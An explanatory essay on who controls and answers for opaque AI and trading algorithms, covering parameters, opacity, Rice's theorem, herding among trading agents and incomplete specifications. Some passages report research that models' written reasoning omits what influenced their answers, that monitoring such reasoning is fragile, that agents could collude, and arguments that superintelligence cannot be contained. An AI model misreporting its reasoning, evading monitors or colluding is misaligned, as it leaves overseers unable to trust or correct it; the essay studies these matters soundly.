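# Who controls, and who answers for, the conclusions of opaque AI and trading algorithms

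## What does the person who sets the parameters control?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds and other financial instruments by computer programs. A person gives the program instructions in advance, and it then sends orders to an exchange, often faster than anyone could read them. Similarly, people prepare the AI systems that steer cars, sort job applications or write software, but do not choose each result individually. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have long disagreed about how far the people who prepare such systems control the results, and when they must answer for them.

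Much of the disagreement starts from the word "parameter", a value that fixes how a program behaves. The glossary entry *algorithmic trading* in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, covers trading in which a computer determines individual parameters of an order (whether to place it, when, at what price, for how many shares) with little or no human intervention. Under a companion provision, which Better Regulation reproduces as *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, the computer decides "according to pre-determined parameters". So a person sets some parameters beforehand, and the program works out others for each order from those and from the market. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any single parameter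 of the order, even if people also step in.

### A program with three settings

Suppose a firm runs a small program that trades one company's shares for a client. A person sets three parameters, and everything else comes from the market. The first is a price limit of £10, the most the program will pay for a share. The second is a maximum position of 50,000 shares, at which the program stops buying. The third is a selling rate of 10 per cent. From three o'clock until the market closes at half past four, the program buys nothing and each minute sells one share for every ten that other people traded in the minute before, at whatever price buyers offer.

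The person can prove tonight, from the text of the program, that the client will never hold more than 50,000 shares or pay more than £10 for any of them. The most the client can lose, excluding fees, is therefore £500,000, and only if the shares become worthless.

Other facts depend on the market. If the price never falls to £10, the program does nothing all day. If it does buy 50,000 shares, the time it takes to sell them depends on how much everyone else trades, because it sells at 10 per cent of their volume. When others trade 20,000 shares a minute, the program sells 2,000 a minute and finishes in 25 minutes. On a quiet afternoon, when others trade 1,000 a minute, it sells 100 a minute, which adds up to 9,000 by the close and leaves the client holding 41,000 overnight. In a panic, when others trade 200,000 a minute, the same rate is reckless, because the program sells everything in two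 and a half minutes, probably into a falling price.

Tomorrow's orders can be written as *f*(*s*, *m*), where *f* is the program, *s* the settings and *m* everything the market does. Tonight the person knows *f* and *s* but not *m*. The settings fix a fact about tomorrow's trades if it is true of *f*(*s*, *m*) for every *m* that could occur. They therefore fix the £500,000 ceiling but not the actual profit or loss, which depends on *m*.

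### When training finds the parameters

A neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, could replace the selling rule. The engineers choose the data (such as five years of minute-by-minute market records), the training objective (raise as much money as possible from the sale, on average) and the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect). Training runs the network over the records many times, each time shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised more money. The resulting weights are parameters, as the £10 is, but no person picked them, and usually nobody can say what a given weight is for.

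A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour mainly from parameters found in training rather than from rules a person wrote. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe the difference as one of specification, since nobody has designed such systems with a complete and explicit statement of how to reach their outputs.

Replacing the 10 per cent rule with a network makes it harder for the person who sets the parameters to predict what the program will do in a given case. Under the rule, that person could say in advance that if others trade 20,000 shares in a minute, the program will sell 2,000. The only general way to find out what the network will do is to run it on that case, and there are far more cases than anyone can try. The firm keeps the £500,000 ceiling, provided the engineers leave the price limit and the maximum position outside the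 network, as ordinary code that blocks any order in breach of them.

*From coder to creator* (2009), a book chapter on learning machines, describes this as a change in the programmer's role, from a coder with complete control over the program to a mere creator of software that develops by itself. The description of the coder is fair only if control over the program is not taken to mean control over its results. The person with three settings had complete control over the program but very little over the profit. The description of the creator best fits systems that keep learning while in use. Many networks stop learning before release, and their weights are then as fixed as any price limit.

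### Determinism and predictability

If a trained network's weights stay fixed and nobody has built in a random draw, it is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The three-setting program is deterministic too, but this doesn't mean that somebody could predict the outputs of both.

The inference fails. *Determinism and Indeterminism*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the core of determinism as "unique evolution", which means roughly that the same state of a system always leads to the same later states. It treats predictability as neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Unlike determinism, which is a property of the system, predictability also depends on who is trying to predict, what information they have and how much time.

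The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. His challengers would not have known the program's rule, whereas a trading firm knows its algorithm's rule but lacks the input. Even someone who has both may not have worked out the result. Turing said machines often surprised him mainly because he had not calculated enough or had calculated in a hurry. He thought it a fallacy, to which philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, to suppose that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

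Turing was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* objects that he changed the subject, because Lovelace wrote about originating and he replied about surprise. The objection looks right as a reading of Lovelace, but surprise is the more useful topic for questions of control, because an unexpected loss is just as large whether or not the machine originated anything.

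The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that a finite agent may be unable to predict even a well-defined part of the world for a limited time, because tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. It adds that, conversely, some things are highly predictable without being deterministic. For example, a program that tosses a fair coin each minute to decide whether to buy one share is not deterministic, and nobody can forecast its next move, but over 10,000 minutes it will almost certainly buy between 4,850 and 5,150 shares.

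Because the program is deterministic, a firm that has kept it and all its inputs can rerun yesterday's trading, get the same orders and trace a loss step by step. This helps a great deal with explaining what happened, but it doesn't help the firm forecast tomorrow's inputs.

### Four points of control

Control here means the ability to make a system's behaviour follow one's purposes by designing, limiting, steering or stopping it. It doesn't require prediction; a driver who cannot predict the traffic can still brake. People can exercise control when they design the system, when they decide to deploy it, while it runs, and when they repair it afterwards. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a set of technical standards that Britain took over from EU law, is unusually clear about who has control at each stage.

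The developer, who builds the system, controls its design. The regulation requires a firm to have set methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm. Before deployment, the firm must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The person who chooses the three settings does so at this design stage, and may be away from the system by three o'clock the next day.

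The deployer, the party that puts the system to use, decides whether to deploy it. Under the regulation, someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment and each substantial update. That person may not have written any of the code and may not be able to follow it, but can refuse authorisation without understanding it. This makes authorisation an important point of control for systems that nobody can fully explain.

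While the program runs, control passes to the operator, the person who watches it. The regulation assigns this monitoring to both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk-control staff who do not report to that trader. The firm must also have a kill switch that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The switch cannot reverse sales that the program has already made.

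The developer usually also makes repairs, under managers' supervision, and these can affect only later runs. The firm must review its algorithms every year, fix the deficiencies it finds, and record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when.

All these people may work in the same office at a trading firm. When a firm buys its system from a vendor, some of them work elsewhere, and the firm can typically set outer limits and switch the program off but cannot rebuild it. Under the regulation, the firm keeps its duty even when a vendor does the work. For example, it may test in a vendor's environment but remains fully responsible for the testing. In practice, national supervisors have diverged on outsourcing, testing and governance, among other areas, according to guidance ESMA (2026) issued to them in February.

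### Causing a loss and answering for it

Suppose the three-setting program has bought 50,000 shares at £10 each for a client, whom the firm has guaranteed against losing more than £50,000 in a day. Just before 3 p.m., a stranger posts a false report that the company is bankrupt, and other people start trading 200,000 shares a minute. The program sells all its shares in two and a half minutes at an average of £6, losing the client £200,000.

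| Relation | Question | On this afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Whose acts helped to bring the loss about? | The stranger, the designer, the manager who authorised the program, the panicked sellers |
| Controlling | Who could have limited or stopped it? | The designer and the manager beforehand; the operator, for two and a half minutes |
| Predicting | Who could see it coming? | Nobody saw this loss coming; the designer could foresee losses of this sort |
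| Being to blame | Who did wrong and could fairly have acted otherwise? | The stranger; the designer only if it was careless to set no lowest selling price |
| Being answerable | Who must explain and justify what happened? | The manager, to the client and the regulator |
| Being liable | Who must pay, or face punishment? | The firm, which owes the client £150,000 under its guarantee; perhaps the stranger |

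The list of causes is long because the test for being a cause is easy to pass. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. The false report and the 10 per cent rule both count, because neither would have produced this loss without the other. In their framework, causation is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for legal liability. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) likewise treats it as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, which means that someone must answer for an outcome and can face consequences for it.

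Blame requires much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) identifies three conditions in most accounts: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, an ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) adds that the person must be a moral agent and must have done something wrong. According to that paper, the main difficulty in blaming AI developers lies in the causality and knowledge conditions. The wrongdoing condition matters particularly in finance, because everyone who trades freely takes known risks and a loss is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

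A person can be answerable without any of that. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and justification of its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The manager may explain the afternoon so well that nobody has a complaint, but the manager still had a duty to explain it. Such a duty can also exist before any loss occurs. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

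A firm can be liable even if nobody was careless. Under the guarantee, it must pay because it broke a term of a contract. Porter and colleagues also mention vicarious liability, under which, typically, an employer is liable in civil law for an employee's wrong.

Writers do not use these words uniformly. Johnson remarks that "responsible", "accountable", "blameworthy" and "liable" are sometimes used interchangeably, and what Porter and colleagues call moral accountability is close to what the table calls being to blame. This matters because some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Johnson replies that people may decide to release a system they cannot understand or control, but that this decision does not commit anyone to an arrangement in which nobody answers for it.

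### The kind of outcome and the particular outcome

For the table's entry on prediction, it helps to distinguish a particular outcome from a kind of outcome, meaning a set of outcomes that have something in common. Nobody could have predicted the night before that the program would sell 50,000 shares at an average of £6 just after three. But the designer could have predicted, from the selling rule alone, that the program would sell very fast at bad prices in a panic.

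Turing used much the same distinction for another purpose. He wrote that a digital computer could not predict exactly what answer a differential analyser (a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities) would give to a problem, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of pi, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A person can know what kind of output to expect from a machine without knowing much about how it works.

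The FCA's standards depend on a firm being able to anticipate kinds of trouble without knowing when it will happen. They require a yearly stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and of trading from the previous six months, and plans that cover a range of adverse scenarios, such as the loss of a data centre or of critical data. They do not require the firm to forecast its trades.

Such foresight is more useful when the kind of outcome is described specifically. "It may lose money" suggests no precaution, because it is true of every trading program. But if the person setting the parameters knows that the program sells faster when everybody else is selling, they can cap its sales at 2,000 shares a minute. With that cap, the sale on the bad afternoon would have taken 25 minutes, and the operator would have had ten times as long to reach the kill switch. The person who set the parameters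 could therefore have controlled this kind of outcome without being able to predict any instance of it. The cap would also slow down a client who wants to sell quickly because the company really has gone bankrupt.

The distinction also affects the knowledge condition for blame. People who build or run trading programs would hardly ever be to blame if blame required foreseeing the particular outcome, but they could be quite often if foreseeing the kind of outcome is enough. The question then is which kinds they should have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a case from the early Internet in which a programmer released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself. He knew it would spread, but it multiplied much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that Friedman, a scholar who discussed the case, asked whether the programmer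 had really been negligent. The entry says nobody would accept that excuse today, because worms and viruses are now familiar.

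## Why can the builder not predict what the system will conclude?

The designer of the three-setting program could foresee the panic sale by reading one line, the selling rule. If a network replaces the rule, there is no such line to read. Even with the rule in place, the designer would have predicted badly if a dozen other firms were running programs that responded to this one. Builders fail to predict their systems for several unrelated reasons. A court order or a simpler design can remove some of them, but others remain however much anyone spends.

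### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the court ordered a score from COMPAS, a program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The judge cited the score in justifying a six-year prison sentence. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated it, because its developer, Equivant, regards the algorithm as a trade secret.

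*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) starts from this case and defines opacity as being difficult to understand or explain. COMPAS is an example of what Chesterman calls proprietary opacity. Complex opacity arises when only specialists can understand a system, often because different parties have added to it over the years. Systems such as deep neural networks have natural opacity, because their behaviour comes from training and not from a decision tree that somebody wrote. His example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. Lee said that in their first game it made a move no human would have played, and people saw only later that the move had set up its win.

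The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew up a similar list in 2016, in *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Her three kinds of opacity are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which handles many variables at once, and the scale on which people reason. The lists differ mainly in the second item, where Burrell has technical illiteracy, which describes a person who never learned to read code, instead of complexity, which describes the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think people often overlook Burrell's point that opacity can depend on the user as well as on the machine.

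| Burrell | Chesterman | What helps | Does it stop the builder predicting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Proprietary | A court order to disclose | No, the builder knows the secret |
| Technical illiteracy | Complex | Teaching people to read code; calling experts | Sometimes, if many people built the system over many years |
| Scale and form of machine learning | Natural | New forms of explanation, simpler models, or leaving the decision to people | Yes |

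So the remedies that lawyers know best mostly help outsiders. A court could have ordered Equivant to show Loomis the algorithm, and an expert could have explained it to him, but neither step would have taught Equivant anything. Disclosure would also help a trading firm that buys its program from a vendor, because the firm, like Loomis, cannot see the vendor's secrets.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) examines four objections to full disclosure: private data may leak, people may game the system, companies may lose their competitive edge, and readers may learn little because the algorithm is hard to interpret. Gaming is a serious problem in trading. A rival who knew the 10 per cent rule could treat each burst of trading after three o'clock as notice of a sale to come, and sell first. De Laat concludes that,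 for now, only oversight bodies should see everything. Outsiders can still test a closed system by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, but he notes that this is laborious and yields limited information.

Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but never manages to, because it has too many weights or because the developer retrains it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its builder, is in a position to understand it at all. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their case for opacity in practice is convincing. For opacity in principle, they argue that training settles part of the program without a person necessarily overseeing it or knowing which parts came from the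 data. This shows that people might not know how the system works, but not that they could never find out.

### Every weight known, and still no account

It may seem odd that engineers can hold a complete list of a network's weights and be unable to say what it will do. A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose training has replaced the 10 per cent rule with a network that has two inputs: *a*, the number of shares, in thousands, that others traded in the last minute, and *b*, the number of pence by which the price fell in that minute. It computes

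*c* = *a* − 2*b*

shares to sell = 100 × max(0, *c*) + 300 × max(0, −*c*)

where max(0, *c*) is *c* if *c* is positive and zero otherwise. When others trade 20,000 shares and the price holds steady, the network sells 2,000, just as the old rule did. If the price falls by 5p it sells 1,000, and if it falls by 10p it sells nothing. But at 15p it sells 3,000, and at 20p it sells 6,000.

If an engineer raises one of the weights from 2 to 3, the network sells fewer shares after a 5p fall (500 instead of 1,000) and more after a 15p fall (7,500 instead of 3,000). Nobody could therefore say what that weight is for without mentioning the other weights and the state of the market. Because there are only six weights, a patient reader can still work out that the network sells less in a small fall and far more in a large one. That is an account of the network, meaning a statement much shorter than the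 list of cases that lets a person tell what will happen in a case without running the network.

A more realistic network might take an hour of minute-by-minute prices and volumes, which makes 120 inputs, and pass them through 50 units that each switch on or off as max(0, *c*) does. It has about 6,000 weights, which the engineers can print on a few dozen pages. For any one pattern of units on and off, the output is a weighted sum that takes only simple arithmetic to calculate. But 50 units have 2⁵⁰ patterns, more than a quadrillion, and each can have a different sum. Large language models, the networks trained on text that underlie chatbots and AI agents, have billions of weights.

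Training gives no reason to expect a short account of all those sums, though one might exist. It adjusts the weights towards whatever makes more money, and a network doesn't score better because people can describe it. Training also doesn't lead to a single correct network that engineers could work out beforehand. De Laat explains that most machine learning procedures take the best step available at each point, with no guarantee of reaching the best overall result, and compares the work to engineering that looks for a good enough solution.

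For some purposes, engineers don't need an explanation of how a system works. Chesterman points out that medicine accepts drugs based on clinical trials even when nobody is sure how they work. Similarly, a firm can run its network on thousands of past days and report how often it sold too fast. The results give the firm a fair idea of what kinds of outcome to expect, as long as future days resemble the past ones. An unusual day is likely to produce a pattern of activity in the network's units that never occurred in testing.

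Alternatively, the firm can choose a model that people can understand. De Laat recommends this even if the model is somewhat less accurate. This may well be worthwhile for the selling program, since a more sophisticated selling rule would probably gain little compared with the loss from one bad afternoon. A firm that needs a program to read company reports has no equally simple substitute.

### Looking inside the network, and reading its reasoning

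Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained model produces its outputs. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how particular groups of internal signals led to outputs in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, the researchers found signals for possible rhyme words before it had begun the line. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Yet when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

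These results count against the strongest claims about opacity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) introduces the term "asymmetric understanding" for cases where one party cannot, even in principle, interpret the other's decision rule in concepts she has. He thinks AI agents will put people in this position, because the agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate them. But researchers found a plan to end a line with a certain rhyme inside a network, and that is an ordinary human concept. Brunnermeier may still be right about a trader who has to deal with an agent at short notice and has no research team.

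The sum also shows why asking a model to explain itself isn't enough. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can monitor these steps for signs of trouble. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested how complete this written reasoning is. They put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. A monitor that reads the steps will therefore catch some of what influences an answer but miss much of it.

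*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by researchers from several companies and institutes, calls monitoring a model's written reasoning steps a new but fragile opportunity, because changes in how developers train models could make those steps less informative. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports that monitorability decreased. This is consistent with the 2025 paper's warning, but one developer's report on one model doesn't establish a trend. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that developers struggle to make their models explainable and replicable, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

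Replicability is partly a separate and easier problem. Developers usually have a language model choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Klement, in *Flippin' heck*, describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash, a light Google model, recommend whether to buy, hold or sell shares in each of the 100 largest American companies, based on their quarterly reports and earnings calls. When they ran it again on the same text, the recommendation changed in about 11 per cent of cases for the reports and 9 per cent for the calls. Klement attributes this to hallucination, where a model makes things up, but two runs can give different answers without either containing a false statement.

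A firm can remove much of this variation by switching off the random choice, but that would not remove another effect in the same experiment. The researchers also had four models summarize the text in its 20 most important points, with instructions to keep what mattered for the decision, and gave Gemini the summary instead of the full text. The recommendation differed from the one based on the full text in between a quarter and a third of cases. Some of that difference is the same random variation, but most of it seems to come from the changed wording and the lost detail. A builder who links several models in a chain, as builders of AI agents do, has to expect such changes at each link.

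### What no checker can do

Suppose a firm gives up on understanding its trading programs and wants only a checker, a program that reads the text of any trading program and answers, correctly and in finite time, whether the client could ever lose more than £500,000. A theorem published in 1953 by the American logician Henry Gordon Rice implies that no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never loses more than £500,000", rather than properties of its text, such as "is under 200 lines long". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. The theorem states that for every non-trivial property of what programs do, no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have it.

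The proof for the loss limit starts with any program *P* and any input *x*. We can write a trading program *T* that first runs *P* on *x* without sending any orders, then buys 100,000 shares at £10 if that run ever finishes. A holding that cost £1 million can lose more than £500,000, so *T* can breach the limit if *P* finishes on *x* but not if *P* runs forever. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether *P* finishes on *x* by writing *T* and checking it.

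But no program can compute the answer to that question for every *P* and *x*, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. If some program *H* could, a programmer could use it to write another program, *D*. *D* takes the text of a program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, running forever if *H*'s output is yes and stopping if it is no. When *D* receives its own text, it therefore finishes if and only if it doesn't finish. This is impossible, so *H* cannot exist, and neither can the checker. For other properties, the proof has *T* copy some program that differs, on that property, from a program that does nothing.

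Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a machine so capable that it can run any program, and ask whether a containment program could check each program before the machine runs it and block any that would harm people. Their example program runs *P* and, if *P* finishes, harms people instead of buying 100,000 shares. A containment program that was always right would again determine whether any given program finishes, which is impossible, so no such containment program can exist. They add that, for similar reasons, no general test could show whether a machine is superintelligent.

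The mathematics is sound, but it supports less than the title suggests. Rice's theorem shows that no single checker can be right about every program. It applies equally to conventional code and AI, and it does not prevent anyone from proving a fact about a particular program, such as the £500,000 ceiling of the three-setting program. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious firm would refuse to run any program that gets this answer, including some harmless ones, such as the odd constructions that the proof depends on.

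Time limits also help. It may be impossible to find out whether *T* ever buys the shares, but it is easy to find out whether it buys them by half past four on a given input, by running it on that input for the number of steps it can take by then. A trained network of fixed size always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking it. The obstacle is the number of cases, which is 10³⁶⁰ if each of the 120 inputs can take 1,000 values.

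Good methods don't check cases one at a time. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 on-off units. They also proved that the general problem for such networks is NP-complete, which means that, in the worst case, the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mathematicians can prove things about small networks, but nobody has a comparable method for the largest language models.

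Programmers can also write software so that it can be proved correct. A team in Australia did this with seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 the team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4 does what its specification requires.

The most practical answer for a trading firm is to put the price limit and the maximum position in separate code that blocks any order that would breach them. Nobody then has to determine whether the trading program itself will obey the limits, because the blocking code can test each order as it comes. No such test exists for harm to people, the property Alfonseca and colleagues chose. A firm may also fail to think of all the limits it needs, and no proof about the code can show whether it has.

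### Programs that respond to one another

Even a firm that had read, tested and proved everything about its own program would still need to predict how other programs in the market will respond to it. Those responses are part of *m* in the first section's formula for tomorrow's orders, *f*(*s*, *m*), where *m* is everything the market does.

Suppose *n* firms happen to run copies of the three-setting program, each with 50,000 shares to sell from three o'clock. Everyone else trades *V* shares a minute, and there are always enough buyers. Each copy sells 10 per cent of what all the others traded in the minute before, so if *x* is the number of shares that each copy sold in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

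0.1 × (*V* + (*n* − 1)*x*)

With *V* at 20,000, a single copy sells 2,000 a minute and finishes in 25 minutes, as its designer expects. With six copies, each copy's rate settles towards 4,000 a minute. The rate settles at *V*/(11 − *n*) whenever the number of copies, *n*, is below 11. With exactly 11, the rate never settles, because each copy sells 2,000 more every minute than in the minute before, and it runs out in the seventh minute. With 21, each copy sells 2,000, then 6,000, then 14,000, and runs out in the fourth minute.

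The designer of any one copy may understand every line of it and still not know *n*. Interpreting or verifying the program doesn't help, because *n* isn't in it. A program that tied its selling rate to trading volume played a part in the American flash crash of May 2010. The firms could learn *n* by sharing their rules with one another, but they have competitive reasons not to. A regulator could collect the rules from all of them.

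AI agents may behave alike because firms use the same few language models. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in a June 2026 speech that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) adds that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude. In November, the committee judged that harm could follow even if each agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

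Financial firms already use AI agents, but few give them much freedom. In October 2026 the Bank and the FCA published a survey that 105 financial firms answered in full. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of these firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Business Quarter, some 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

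In Project Logos, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated financial market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study how such agents might behave together. Some of the portfolio managers in it follow fixed rules and others are language-model agents. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says researchers will compare how the two kinds allocate money under controlled conditions. They will also study how the language-model agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. BIS's poster for the project adds the aims of studying amplification under stress and testing interventions. Breeden hopes the work will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which traders all buy or sell together. She also wants it to explore remedies, such as a market-wide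 kill switch for faulty models.

Project Logos has not yet published results. BIS lists it as ongoing, and Business Quarter wrote in late November 2026 that the Bank was still examining the question. The evidence so far comes from smaller experiments, and not all of them support the fear of herding.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues on the European Central Bank (ECB) website, describes a game in which AI investors each decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Some investors used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action pays best, and all of these withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Anand and colleagues trace this to the "hot stove effect": a learner that has had a bad result from an action stops trying it, and so never discovers that it usually turns out well. Investors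 that used language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but when the fund's condition was middling, they failed to coordinate and their withdrawals were harder to predict.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) is even more reassuring. In its experiments, language models traded an asset whose true value the researchers controlled, sometimes against copies of the same model and sometimes against different ones, with no outside price to guide them. They kept prices closer to the true value than human traders do, and formed fewer bubbles. This was true even when every trader was the same model, which suggests that similar agents need not be dangerous if they share a sensible estimate of value. It is less clear what would happen if they shared a mistake, or if they all had to sell at once for reasons unrelated to value, as the copies of the three-setting program do.

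Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a more worrying experiment. The economist Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the facts about a share, such as its recent price movements and analysts' opinions, and compared the resulting valuations. The more capable a model was, the less its valuations varied across the scenarios. An investor who relied on such a model would get less protection from holding many different shares, because the model's errors would tend to go in the same direction. Klement notes that removing noise from a model's answers is normally an improvement. A firm can predict its agent more easily if it makes the agent more consistent, but if every firm does this, fewer of their errors will cancel out in the market.

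## Why can the unwanted outcomes not all be ruled out in advance?

Code that blocks every order above £10 works because somebody thought of price and could express the limit as a number. Rice's theorem concerns whether a checker can tell if programs respect such a limit, but someone has to write the limit down first. A system's specification is the written statement of what it should do, including its objective and limits. Specifications nearly always leave out something their writers care about.

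### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought such omissions dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. He cited machines that learned to play draughts, such as IBM's, and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

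He was warning about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people can't step in before the action is complete. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games, because nobody has enough experience of real war of this kind. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country.

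Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a famous draughts program, replied in the same journal four months later. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel kept to this view, and later wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

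Samuel was right that the machine has only the purposes people give it, but in the bottle factory those are enough to cause the unwanted outcome. The owner put in "maximum productivity", and the unsaleable bottles follow from that. Wiener's danger therefore lies in what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because an owner can intend maximum output without intending, or even noticing, everything it leads to.

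### A billion situations

Suppose what a client wants the selling program to do depends on thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the price is falling, whether the bad news is true, and whether the client needs cash today. These conditions can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion situations. A person who considered one every second, without sleeping, would need 34 years. With ten more conditions, it would take almost 35,000 years. A computer could run through the situations much faster, but only the client knows what the client would want in each.

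Nobody writes specifications one situation at a time, because one rule can cover many situations. The rule "if volume is high, the price is falling and the holding is large, sell at most 2,000 shares a minute" specifies three conditions and leaves 27 open, so it applies to 2²⁷ situations, about 134 million. Its author probably pictured only a handful of them, such as the panic after a false report of bankruptcy. In half of the 134 million, the bad news is true, and the client would probably want to sell faster. The author can add an exception for true reports, but that exception covers 67 million situations, some of which need their own exceptions, for example if the client has promised the company's lenders not to sell.

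A rule can be good however many situations it has to cover. If the client's only wish is never to own more than 50,000 shares, one line states it. But when the client's wishes depend on many conditions at once, nobody can check every situation a rule covers to find the ones it gets wrong.

People may also recognise what they want without being able to state it. An article on artificial intelligence in Fortune (1964) quoted the observation that the basis on which a person classifies things is often unknown even to that person and too complex to spell out.

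### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists faced this problem with contracts long before programmers did. A complete contingent contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write one. They can't imagine every situation, and drafting terms for rare ones may cost more than it is worth. They also leave out things that a court could not verify. Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

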